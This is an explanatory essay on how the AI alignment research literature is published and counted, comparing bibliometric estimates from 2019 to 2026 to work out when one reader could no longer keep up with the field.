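# When alignment research became too large for one person to read

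## Where alignment research is published and what reading all of it meant

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. For example, an assistant that learns from people's ratings may learn to give answers that raters like instead of answers that are true, and alignment researchers try to work out when this happens and how to prevent it. Alignment is one part of technical AI safety, which is technical work on preventing harm from AI systems. Technical AI safety also includes problems that have little to do with a system's goals, such as keeping an image classifier accurate when someone has tampered with the image.

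Until about 2019, a diligent reader could follow nearly everything written on alignment, and a few tried to. How well they covered it depends on how one defines the field and what counts as having read something.

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as alignment research. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, use the term for the whole effort to make machine intelligence turn out well for people, including work on how societies should govern the transition to advanced AI. The founders of the new, peer-reviewed Alignment Journal called alignment "a broad and often contested label" when they announced it in March 2026, and they are unlikely, for now, to consider papers on governance. A commenter on *An Alignment Journal*, the LessWrong copy of the announcement, objected even to this narrower scope. The commenter took alignment to mean matching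 an AI's values to human values and thought the journal was really about theoretical AI safety. Some of the commenter's own research is on systems that would be harmless because they do not pursue goals without restraint, rather than because their values match human ones.

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled in 2020, covers the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It splits the literature into technical safety, which includes alignment, and "meta safety", which includes forecasting, governance and policy. Riedel and Deibel left out a paper if its authors would probably have written it without any worry about transformative AI. They conceded that judging authors' motives is subjective, but without such a rule they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples (inputs built to fool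 a model), which most researchers study for other reasons.

### The outlets

Much of the informal writing on alignment appears on LessWrong, an open discussion site. Anyone can open an account and post, though the moderators hold a newcomer's first post to a higher standard. They also restrict machine-written text. An early rule allowed AI assistance only if the author spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. When the moderators revised the policy in March 2026, they admitted that the style requirement amounted to a ban. They had enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

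The Alignment Forum is a more selective site that shares LessWrong's software and database. The LessWrong team announced a trial version on 10 July 2018 and opened the forum officially on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*; it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but only members can post to it directly. In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 FAQ on the forum, the administrators put the membership at 50 to 100 people and warned that working on alignment professionally, even very well, does not guarantee a place. Members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Anyone else can submit a piece for review. The moderators then decide within three days, according to *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the notice shown to submitters,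 and the public can read the piece on LessWrong in the meantime.

Members can publish posts without prior review. Readers vote and comment afterwards, and the administrators described this collective rating as a form of "peer review" (the quotation marks are theirs). It works well for some posts, but the editors of the Alignment Journal consider feedback on forums and other informal outlets extremely uneven, and say that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review.

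Both sites are free to read but not easy to navigate. By the time the forum was three years old, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts there, and the page for beginners recommended four series of posts. One commenter on that page, who arrived in late 2021 and followed the advice literally, found the first series confusing and did not know for some time that there was anything else important to read. Riedel and Deibel thought it infeasible to document every blog post on their subject, so they included only those that had become notable in the community, which an outsider cannot easily judge.

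arXiv is the main server for preprints in computer science, that is, for papers that their authors make public before peer review or without it. (Peer review is the assessment of a paper by other researchers before a journal or conference accepts it.) Moderators screen what comes in, but they do not referee it. Until January 2026 an email address from a reputable university or research institute was enough for a first submission. Since 21 January first-time submitters have needed the endorsement of an established arXiv author in their own field, a change that Library Learning Space (2026) attributes to a rising tide of fraudulent papers, many of them AI-generated. An endorser vouches that the paper suits the subject area and need not verify that it is right.

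The server has also tightened two other rules. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025), so a new survey of alignment can no longer go straight onto the server. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors now risk a year's suspension if they leave unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to works that do not exist. An ordinary preprint can meet both rules and still make an unsound argument.

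An outsider who knows a preprint's title can open it on arXiv immediately and for free. Finding relevant papers without a title is harder, because alignment has no section of its own. Most alignment papers are in the general section for artificial intelligence, where Kirchner and colleagues used a classifier, a program that sorts papers into classes, to pick them out. According to its *Spinout FAQ*, arXiv now receives an average of 24,000 submissions a month across all subjects.

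Kirchner and colleagues grouped the articles by topic and found that theoretical research tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied research on arXiv, so a reader who followed only one would have missed much of the other kind. A few people also wrote much of the forum's theoretical work. In the group labelled alignment foundations, which holds 988 articles, the five most prolific authors have 444 between them, or somewhat fewer if jointly written pieces are counted once. A reader could therefore cover much of that part of the field by following a few authors.

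In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals. Anyone may submit a paper, and submissions go through formal review, often by people who have submitted papers themselves. The Alignment Journal's editors describe these reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated, and say that the conferences favour short-term gains in what AI systems can do over conceptual understanding. They also say that workshops, the smaller meetings that often accompany a conference, filter poorly for quality, and that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. The editors are arguing for their own venue, so they are not neutral, but their criticisms explain why much alignment work never reached formal review. The Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit papers only in September 2026, with Riedel as one of its two managing editors.

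Conference and journal papers are the easiest part of the literature for an outsider to find, because academic search engines cover them well. But they can appear late. Riedel and Deibel give the example of "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares that had been available since at least 2017 and was formally published in 2020. The same research may well exist as both a preprint and a published paper, with different dates, and a careless count will include it twice.

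Companies and research institutes also publish blog posts and reports on their own sites, without needing outside review. Kirchner and colleagues collected 479 items from the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on alignment theory since the field's early years, and 10 from the safety blog of the AI company DeepMind. They also found 323 reports that existed only as PDF files. An outsider who wants to follow this material has to know which organisations exist and check each one. When Riedel and Deibel asked the organisations for lists of their papers, almost all replied. Riedel and Deibel still expected gaps for the latest year, because researchers had not always told their management what they had released.

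The last outlet is the private Google Doc. In January 2019 Wei Dai, a longstanding contributor to LessWrong, asked on the site, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* Draft articles on AI safety that circulated by invitation often attracted ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who almost never wrote in public. Those who replied explained that authors could choose their critics and make their mistakes in private, and that commenters did not have to defend an offhand remark before strangers. But many of the comments never shaped the final text, and some of the drafts were never published. One participant got into "a couple of important and still unpublished drafts" only by hearing of them by accident and asking for an invitation. No count of the literature includes such documents, and a reader without the right acquaintances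 cannot know what is in them, so even when the field was smallest, only its public part could be read in full.

### The field between 2016 and 2019

That public part was small. Researchers produced a few dozen papers a year in the conventional formats, rising to 73 technical papers in 2019 from the organisations that Riedel and Deibel covered, along with a growing number of forum posts. The best-known estimate of the number of people comes from *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) by Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Shah was puzzled to have 889 subscribers, since most of the technical safety researchers and the strategy and policy researchers together would account for only 100 to 200 of them. He gave this figure in passing, without a census, and because it includes people who worked on strategy and policy, the number doing technical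 work must have been lower still. But he was well placed to make the estimate, and he believed that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter.

Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018 and summarised new papers and posts in it every week. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer, wrote an annual survey from 2016 to help donors compare the organisations working on AI safety. Riedel and Deibel built their database partly to help the same donors and partly to provide a base for later reviews of the field.

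All of them knowingly left things out. Shah found agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent and reason as one, hard to understand, and often skipped good work in it. Larks, in *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, focused on published articles at the expense of blog posts, noting that there were "a lot of rabbit holes". Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of conventionally formatted research from 2016 onwards by organisations with a safety focus. So the claim that one person could once read the whole field is based on people who each read most of it and skipped different parts.

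### What it means to have read the field

"Reading the field" can mean three things, each harder than the last. The first is knowing that an item exists, so that one could find it when it became relevant. The second is knowing its main claim well enough to state what the authors say they have shown and roughly how. The third is checking the argument, by following the proof or by going through the experiment's design and asking whether the results support the conclusion.

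Shah's newsletter distinguished all three in practice. It was backed by a large spreadsheet of papers, and Shah was willing to add links to unread papers. Such an entry shows only that the paper exists. Most entries had a summary, which Shah often intended to be more useful than the paper's own abstract, introduction and conclusion. Readers of the summary would know the main claim, but Shah still recommended the paper itself to anyone who wanted to "really understand the results".

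Full-literature awareness means knowing of every substantial piece of work in a field and its main claim, without necessarily having checked those claims. A diligent reader in 2018 could plausibly have met this standard. It is useful because it lets a researcher see when someone has already tried an idea or when two groups are working on the same problem. Reading every piece carefully is a much stricter standard.

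Shah considered whether summaries gave some subscribers only an illusion of understanding, and thought it implausible. In agent foundations, however, even a reader as well informed as Shah could know that a paper existed and was good without feeling able to summarise it.

Checking is also far more expensive. The Alignment Journal expects to pay a reviewer $500 to $2,000 to review one paper thoroughly, with a nominal deadline of four weeks. Even that may not be enough for experimental work, because a careful reader can find a flaw in an experiment's design but can't tell whether the results replicate without running it again.

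## Counting the literature

Estimates of how many papers researchers publish on alignment and AI safety each year range from a few hundred to more than nine thousand. The estimates come from searches of different outlets using different methods, but most of the spread comes from different rules about what belongs to the field. All of them show that the literature is growing. At three of the main machine learning conferences, the number of safety papers has risen every year since 2019, most steeply between 2023 and 2024.

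### Lists kept by hand

Riedel and Deibel compiled a list of papers to count by asking 17 organisations with a safety focus for their papers, searching existing reviews for references, and judging each item themselves. They found 73 technical papers from these organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, and could not explain the drop.

Most of the decline was in conference papers, which the pandemic could explain, but conference papers on governance and strategy increased in the same year. Slow reporting by the organisations should also have affected both kinds of work. The fall is even stranger given how Riedel and Deibel dated papers. They dated a preprint by its first appearance and moved it to the year of publication once a journal or conference had published it, which shifts papers out of earlier years and into the latest one.

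The fall was much smaller when papers from outside the 17 safety organisations are included, from 92 technical papers in the database for 2019 to 82 for 2020. Papers from outside those organisations rose from 19 to 32, although Riedel and Deibel had looked for these less thoroughly. With blog posts also included, the total rose from 125 to 161. Some research may have moved to blogs or to other institutions, but Riedel and Deibel did not think their data were strong evidence of this.

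Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected that the list favoured large organisations and missed much academic work. He pointed to two papers from the same year, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The list included the one with co-authors at DeepMind and left out the other, which had four times as many citations. Steinhardt thought the bias hurt junior PhD students most. Riedel replied that the list was biased towards small safety organisations, because they answered emails. He and Deibel had no easy way to track researchers outside such organisations. They had tried consulting experts and following citations from paper to paper, but both methods took too many hours per new paper.

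A language model can now do much of that work. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post by a former quantitative trader new to the field, describes a database that began with about 350 papers. The trader collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these. Anthropic's model Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. Later additions brought the database to nearly 4,000 papers.

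This method finds academic papers that no safety organisation would have reported, but only if they cite the right earlier papers. The results therefore depend on the choice of the first 350 papers, and the trader expected gaps, especially in 2020 and 2021. Readers soon found other gaps. The database had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), and it lacked two papers from the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish.

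### Search terms and trained classifiers

A list can only contain what its keepers hear about. The alternative is to use a program to pick out the relevant papers from a large collection.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used search terms to count the literature. They adjusted their queries on the bibliographic database Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic, then ran the same queries on Web of Science and Google Scholar. They found a significant increase in research since 2015. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. For example, they had to leave out work on verifying AI systems because every query for it returned too many off-topic results.

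The results also had little to do with alignment. *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most technical articles of any journal, with 249, and the keyword "fuzzy systems" appeared 929 times. Much of the growth came from papers on explaining the output of ordinary prediction software. Few papers covered reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure it is supposed to maximise.

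Kirchner and colleagues turned to a classifier after their own list proved misleading. They first counted Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers gathered from bibliographies, newsletters and their own reading. Output rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. The opening of the forum in 2018 must account for part of this rise, since people had previously posted similar work elsewhere. The number of arXiv papers also dropped sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising, which was harder to explain.

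The drop came from outdated sources. Kirchner and colleagues had started from Riedel and Deibel's database and added other bibliographies, many of which nobody had updated since 2020, so recent papers were missing. The 2020 decline in Riedel and Deibel's own count may have had a similar cause, although a delay in finding papers would not explain why only the number of technical papers fell.

To find the missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. They then trained a classifier to tell their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that these had cited, holding back a fifth of each group for testing. On the test papers it reached an AUC of 0.75, which means it would score a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen cited paper three times out of four. Guessing would give 0.5. The test was fairly hard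 because many of the cited papers were close to the field. The classifier easily distinguished papers on quantum physics from alignment papers.

Kirchner and colleagues then ran their classifier on arXiv's whole artificial intelligence section and accepted every paper that scored above 75%. This produced 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had collected by hand. With these papers included, the arXiv count rose as fast as the forum's.

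Alignment papers are a small minority in that section, so even a low rate of false positives can leave the corrected count with more wrong papers than correct ones. If 1,000 papers out of 50,000 were about alignment, a classifier that caught half of them and wrongly accepted 5% of the rest would return 500 correct papers and 2,450 wrong ones. These figures are invented, but Kirchner and colleagues gave no error rate for their 75% threshold, so the real mixture is unknown. False positives also increase as the section grows, which would make the curve rise even if the amount of alignment research stayed the same. The age of the source lists is therefore better evidence than the new curve that the decline was false.

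The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, has applied a classifier to a far larger collection. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that its staff wrote simple rules for recognising safety articles, based on keywords and other clues such as the year of publication. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as relevant or irrelevant, and used them to label a large set of articles automatically. ETO then trained its classifier on these rough labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in its collection.

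ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, only 2% of all AI research. The current edition of ETO's almanac attributes 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 to authors in the United States, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, or more than 9,000 a year.

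ETO calls its figures estimates and says its classifier produces false positives. The figures also change when ETO revises its data. The earlier edition attributed 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, to American authors. The current edition attributes fewer to them, although it covers a later period and shows American output growing by 66%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which probably explains most of the difference.

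### Language models that read abstracts

Search terms and simple classifiers often give wrong results for words with several meanings. In machine learning, "alignment" can refer to human values or to matching up two images. A language model can usually identify the intended meaning from the abstract, and by 2026 such models had become cheap enough to run on every paper at a conference.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, published on LessWrong in 2026, counts the AI safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019 and sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers in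 the safety class.

| Conference year | Classed as safety | All accepted papers | Safety as a percentage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because the study came out before that year's NeurIPS. Even so, those two conferences accepted a third more safety papers in 2026 than all three combined had in 2025.

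A second study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Serena Oduro, November 2026), examines how AI safety research treats anti-Black racism, which required identifying which papers are about safety. It counts 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, while the LessWrong study counts only 744 for 2025.

Most of the gap comes from the choice of conferences. Silva covered the same three and added seven more: the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. The two studies have almost the same number of accepted papers for the shared conferences in 2025, 12,319 in Silva's and 12,249 in the other. If 6.1% of Silva's 12,319 were about safety, as in the other study, that would be about 750 of the 1,282 safety papers Silva counted. The remaining 530 or so would be just under 7% of the 7,841 papers at the other seven conferences. That share is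 quite plausible, so the results give no reason to suspect that the two studies define safety very differently.

The two definitions are very similar. Silva counts research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and sorts papers into four classes with almost the same names as those in the LessWrong study. The main difference is that, after a first screening, Silva used a second model to rate how central safety was to each paper and dropped those that mentioned it only as a side issue. This reduced 3,172 candidates to 2,182 over the six years. Without this step, the count for 2025 would have been about 300 to 400 papers higher.

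Safety's share of accepted papers is also similar in the two studies: 1.5% in both for 2023, 4.2% and 4.0% for 2024, and 6.1% and 6.4% for 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both studies used models from the DeepSeek family and nearly the same classes, so they could easily share a mistake.

Silva tested for errors by giving samples of the papers to a model from a different developer, Google's Gemma 4. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first screening in 98% of cases. They agreed on whether safety was central enough in 85%, but most papers pass this test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers then judged the disputed papers and sided with the original model on 29 of the 34 disagreements about centrality. This is reassuring,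 though only one person judged the papers, and the check can't catch errors that both models made.

Neither study covers workshop papers, preprints that no conference has accepted, company reports or blog posts. The LessWrong study therefore warns against treating its numbers as a measure of the whole field. Those numbers show how far safety has become part of mainstream machine learning.

The omissions also distort the picture of what safety researchers study. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are on interpretability and 457 are on alignment training, which means training models to behave as intended. Only 27 are on agent foundations, although Kirchner and colleagues had already found 988 articles in their "alignment foundations" group by 2022, most of them on the Alignment Forum. Only nine are on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. A reader who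 relied on conference papers would conclude that hardly anyone worked on agent foundations or control.

### What should count

The definition can change the count even when two studies classify the same papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to check the matches. This left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, which is more than Silva's 2,182 even though NeurIPS and ICML 2025 were not yet available.

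Silva found 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in the new collection and compared the labels. Only 27% counted as safety under the narrower definition. Another 31% were classed as reliability and explanation, 32% as general machine learning, and most of the rest as ethics. Roytburg and Miller had used an older, broader definition of safety, which includes making any model robust to unusual inputs or accurate in estimating its uncertainty. Some of the other papers used safety vocabulary in an unrelated technical sense. The two studies agreed more often on ethics, giving 81% of those papers the same label.

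ETO's definition is wider still. It highlights groups of papers on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from). ETO tried to include everything "in the ballpark" because no authoritative definition exists. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that some people in AI safety welcome this broader use of the term and others object to it. Someone who wants to show that the world neglects catastrophic risks will prefer a narrow count, while someone who wants to show that the field is thriving can cite ETO's 45,000 articles.

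Steinhardt also objected to Riedel and Deibel's rule about authors' motives, which he thought would in practice favor authors with the right affiliation. His example was formal verification of neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a network will behave within certain limits. If researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on it without attracting much academic interest, he argued, the list would have included their papers. The list left out early papers by Eric Wong, Zico Kolter and others that had led many academics to take up the subject, but included follow-up work from DeepMind.

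Riedel agreed that this was inconsistent and said the remedy was to remove most of the DeepMind papers too. Steinhardt instead wanted the list to at least include early papers that had opened up a productive line of research. Riedel liked the idea but felt unable to apply it, because a layman could not tell from the abstracts which papers had been important, and the database was a side project. Riedel added the disputed papers but expected to remove them at the next review.

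Both had a point. Steinhardt's rule would produce a better reading list, since a researcher needs the important results whatever their authors intended. But it requires an expert to judge every paper, which makes the count hard for anyone else to repeat. The language-model studies select papers by the subject of the abstract, regardless of motive or importance, so they include many that Riedel and Deibel would probably have rejected, such as papers by computer security researchers on attacking chatbots.

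These counts also don't show how many papers are worth reading. The trader who built the database with Claude, a newcomer to the field, had the impression that most of its nearly 4,000 papers were not substantive and were written mainly to advance academic careers. The LessWrong study did not score each paper for its relevance to existential risk because language models were poor at this and human judges sometimes contradicted each other. Full-literature awareness requires knowing only the substantial work, so it covers fewer papers than any of these totals, by an unknown amount.

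ETO's figures are far too broad for alignment because they include topics such as gender bias in image databases, which the researchers who tried to follow everything in 2018 were not reading about. The two language-model studies come closest, but they include some work outside alignment and leave out everything that appears only on forums and company websites.

### Forum posts and laboratory publications

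Forum posts are easier to collect than to interpret. On 21 March 2022 Kirchner and colleagues downloaded everything except event announcements from the two main sites, which came to 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 28,252 from LessWrong. The Alignment Forum total averages at most about 580 posts a year, counting from the forum's trial opening in July 2018. The LessWrong total covers every subject discussed there, so it does not show how many posts were about AI. Kirchner and colleagues used the LessWrong posts only for comparison.

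The newer studies do not continue this series. The LessWrong study of conference papers mentions forum posts only as possible future work, and Silva excludes them. The database built with Claude contained very few, because posts seldom appear in the citations it followed. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) drew on all Alignment Forum posts, but its 800 links are a selection for readers. The Alignment Research Dataset, a public collection of papers and posts, is another possible source, but its maintainer has acknowledged that the published copy is out of date. These sources are not enough to show whether forum writing has grown as fast as conference papers.

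There are only partial counts for the AI companies. According to the LessWrong study, 107 of the 2,328 safety papers had at least one author from Google DeepMind, 74 had one from OpenAI and 51 had one from Anthropic. These figures include papers that university researchers led. Google DeepMind's own researchers led 42 of its 107 papers.

Conference papers are also a poor guide to what these companies publish. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 includes IBM, with 241, and the engineering company Robert Bosch, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO's broad definition and the companies' habit of publishing on their own websites help explain this. A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented on the Claude database that the arXiv versions of the two missing papers had almost no citations, and that the web versions of the team's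 papers contained many extra results. The team also posts monthly updates, which the commenter considered valuable.

None of the studies above counts the safety publications on the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anyone counting them would first have to decide what qualifies as a publication. A monthly update with five small results could count as one item, five or none, and a company could double its apparent output by splitting each report in two.

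### Why papers have grown faster than the workforce

The conference figures rose from 9 papers in 2019 to 744 in 2025, an 83-fold increase, which means the count grew by a factor of roughly 2.1 a year on average. Nine papers are too few to be a reliable starting point, but the estimate changes little with other data. Starting from the 26 papers of 2020 gives a factor of just under 2, and Silva's figures for 2020 and 2025 give about 2.1.

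Part of this growth comes from the conferences, which accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, an increase of about 29% a year, but safety's share of those papers also rose 18-fold. The number of safety papers grew unevenly, rising by only a fifth in 2021 but more than tripling in 2024. The much broader literature that ETO tracks grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year, so the faster growth is specific to the narrower subject or to these conferences.

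The number of people in the field has grown much more slowly. Stephen McAleese estimates the workforce by listing organisations that work on AI safety and adding up their staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). In 2022 he put technical AI safety at about 300 FTEs. His 2025 list has 620 FTEs at 68 active organisations, and the curve that best fits his data since 2010 rises by 21% a year.

McAleese's numbers are rough. He found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, and estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he listed at 10 FTEs, thought 18 was closer and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one entry and 40 in the other. The researcher's main criticism, which McAleese accepted, was that the count covered only people at AI safety organisations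 and left out academics who work on safety elsewhere.

Still, errors of this size cannot explain the gap. A workforce growing 21% a year roughly triples in six years, while the number of conference papers grew 83-fold. If the people on McAleese's list had written all the papers, each would have had to publish about 26 times as many in 2025 as in 2019.

More likely, most of the new papers come from people who are not on the list. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* provides data to test this. For each safety paper, a program searched the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgements for a set of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked the matches. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. Papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85%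 of the increase.

By the study's estimate, the search missed about 10% of links. Correcting for this would raise the linked share in 2026 only from 16% to about 17%, so the explanation still holds for most of the growth. Someone who follows only the known safety organisations will miss the great majority of new conference papers on safety.

Growth in the workforce explains only part of the increase, however. Papers with a link increased 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, or more than 60% a year, while a workforce growing at 21% a year would have less than quadrupled. The tiny number of linked papers in 2019 exaggerates the rate. Funding probably matters too, because a university researcher with a grant from a safety funder counts as linked but need not appear on McAleese's list. Open Philanthropy, the largest such funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the papers. Researchers at safety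 organisations may also have started to publish work at conferences instead of on forums. If so, some of the growth is only a change of outlet, but the size of that shift is unknown without yearly forum counts.

A paper without a link may still come from someone who cares a great deal about safety. The researcher who criticised McAleese's list knew of academics who work on safety more or less full time but don't call themselves safety researchers. The figures still show that the literature has spread well beyond the community where, by Shah's 2019 estimate, 100 to 200 people did nearly all the work.

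### The estimates together

The table lists the main estimates. They should not be added together, since many papers appear in several of them.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Technical papers from 17 safety organisations | 2019 and 2020 | 73 and 50 | Misses academics outside these organisations |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum posts and hand-collected arXiv papers | 2017 to 2022 | Under 20 a year, rising to over 400 | Out-of-date source lists |
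| Kirchner and colleagues | arXiv papers chosen by a classifier | Up to 2022 | 4,621 in total | Unknown number of false positives |
| Kirchner and colleagues | All Alignment Forum posts | Up to March 2022 | 2,138 in total | No later figures |
| Kirchner and colleagues | All LessWrong posts | Up to March 2022 | 28,252 in total | Includes every subject |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety papers at three conferences | 2019, 2025 and 2026 | 9, 744 and 999 | No preprints or posts; 2026 lacks NeurIPS |
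| Silva | Safety papers at ten conferences | 2020 and 2025 | 34 and 1,282 | No preprints or posts |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety papers at twelve conferences, broad definition | 2020 to 2025 | 2,874 in total | Lacks NeurIPS and ICML 2025 |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Papers found mainly through citations | Since 2020 | Close to 4,000 in total | Depends on the starting papers |
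| ETO | Articles under a very broad definition | 2017 to 2022 | About 30,000 in total | Mostly outside alignment |
| ETO | The same | 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 in total | The same |
| ETO | The same | 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 in total, worked out from country shares | The same, with revised data |
| Shah | People in technical safety, strategy and policy | 2019 | 100 to 200 | A passing estimate |
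| McAleese | FTEs in technical AI safety | 2022 and 2025 | About 300 and 600 | Covers only listed organisations |

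## Working out when one reader could no longer keep up

A reader falls behind when a year's new literature takes more hours to read than the reader has. If N new items appear in a year, each takes h hours to read and the reader has H hours for reading, this happens once N × h exceeds H. A reader can cover at most H ÷ h items in a year.

The yearly counts supply N, but h and H are assumptions. Suppose a full-time reader spends 1,800 hours a year reading, or 45 weeks of 40 hours. A researcher who reads one day a week has 360 hours. Careful reading takes three hours an item, enough to follow a typical paper's argument and think about its design, but much less than a formal review would need. Quick reading takes twenty minutes, enough to learn the main claim and roughly how the authors support it, so it corresponds to full-literature awareness.

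| Items a reader can cover in a year | Careful (three hours each) | Quick (twenty minutes each) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full-time reader | 600 | 5,400 |
| Reader with one day a week | 120 | 1,080 |

Shah's newsletter suggests that these hours are realistic. The *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* reports that Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue and 700 to 800 hours over the first year, including writing. That is about twice what the one-day-a-week reader has. At three hours an item, it would be enough to read around 250 items, with no time left to write about them.

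### Setting the limits against the yearly counts

The careful reader with one day a week can cover 120 items a year. In 2019 this reader could have read all 92 technical papers in Riedel and Deibel's database, but would have missed five of the 125 items if blog posts counted too. Reading each item seven minutes faster would have closed that gap. In 2020 the gap was much wider, because that year's 161 items would have taken 483 hours to read.

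These totals include only the more notable blog posts. The Alignment Forum as a whole averaged up to 580 posts a year, so a careful part-time reader trying to read all of it was probably behind from 2019, the forum's first full year.

Conference papers took longer to exceed the limit of 120. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 370 in 2024. The ten conferences that Silva covered already had 160 in 2023.

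The careful full-time reader can cover 600 items a year. In both counts, the number of conference papers passed that limit between 2024 and 2025, rising from 370 to 744 in the three-conference count and from 580 to 1,282 in Silva's. Reading the 2025 papers in Silva's count carefully would take 3,846 hours, more than two people's full working time.

That reader has ignored the forums. If the Alignment Forum produced 580 posts a year, a full-time reader who gave each one three hours would have had time for only 20 papers, fewer than the 34 Silva counted in 2020. But 580 is an upper limit, and three hours is too long for many posts because, as Riedel and Deibel point out, a typical blog post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. At one hour a post, the forum would leave time for about 400 papers, which would have been enough until 2024. A careful full-time reader of both therefore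 fell behind sometime between 2020 and 2024.

A quick reader can keep up for longer, but one with a day a week can cover only 1,080 items a year, fewer than the 1,282 papers that Silva counted for 2025. If we count only the three largest conferences, this reader falls behind in 2026. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers that year, so NeurIPS has to add only 82 to pass the limit. It will probably add several hundred, because it accepted 5,286 papers on all subjects in 2025 and its share of safety papers is similar to that of the other two.

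Every conference count is well below the 5,400 items that a quick full-time reader can cover. If Silva's count kept growing by a factor of 2.1 a year, it would pass that limit in 2027. About one in six papers at these conferences would then be about safety, up from one in sixteen in 2025, so slower growth and a later date seem more likely.

Counting preprints could make the date earlier, however. The three largest conferences accept 20 to 30% of the papers they receive. If safety papers are accepted at about the same rate, the 999 accepted in 2026 came from roughly 3,300 to 5,000 submissions. Some of these were the same paper submitted twice, but authors often put rejected papers on arXiv. A quick full-time reader who also wanted to read these preprints may already be close to the limit of what they can read.

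### How the definition of the field changes the date

Under ETO's broad definition, even the quick full-time reader would have fallen behind in 2020, and the careful full-time reader would have had more than five times as many articles as they could read in 2018. These estimates assume that the 312% growth ETO reported from 2018 to 2023 was steady, in which case its 45,000 articles included about 3,300 from 2018 and 5,800 from 2020.

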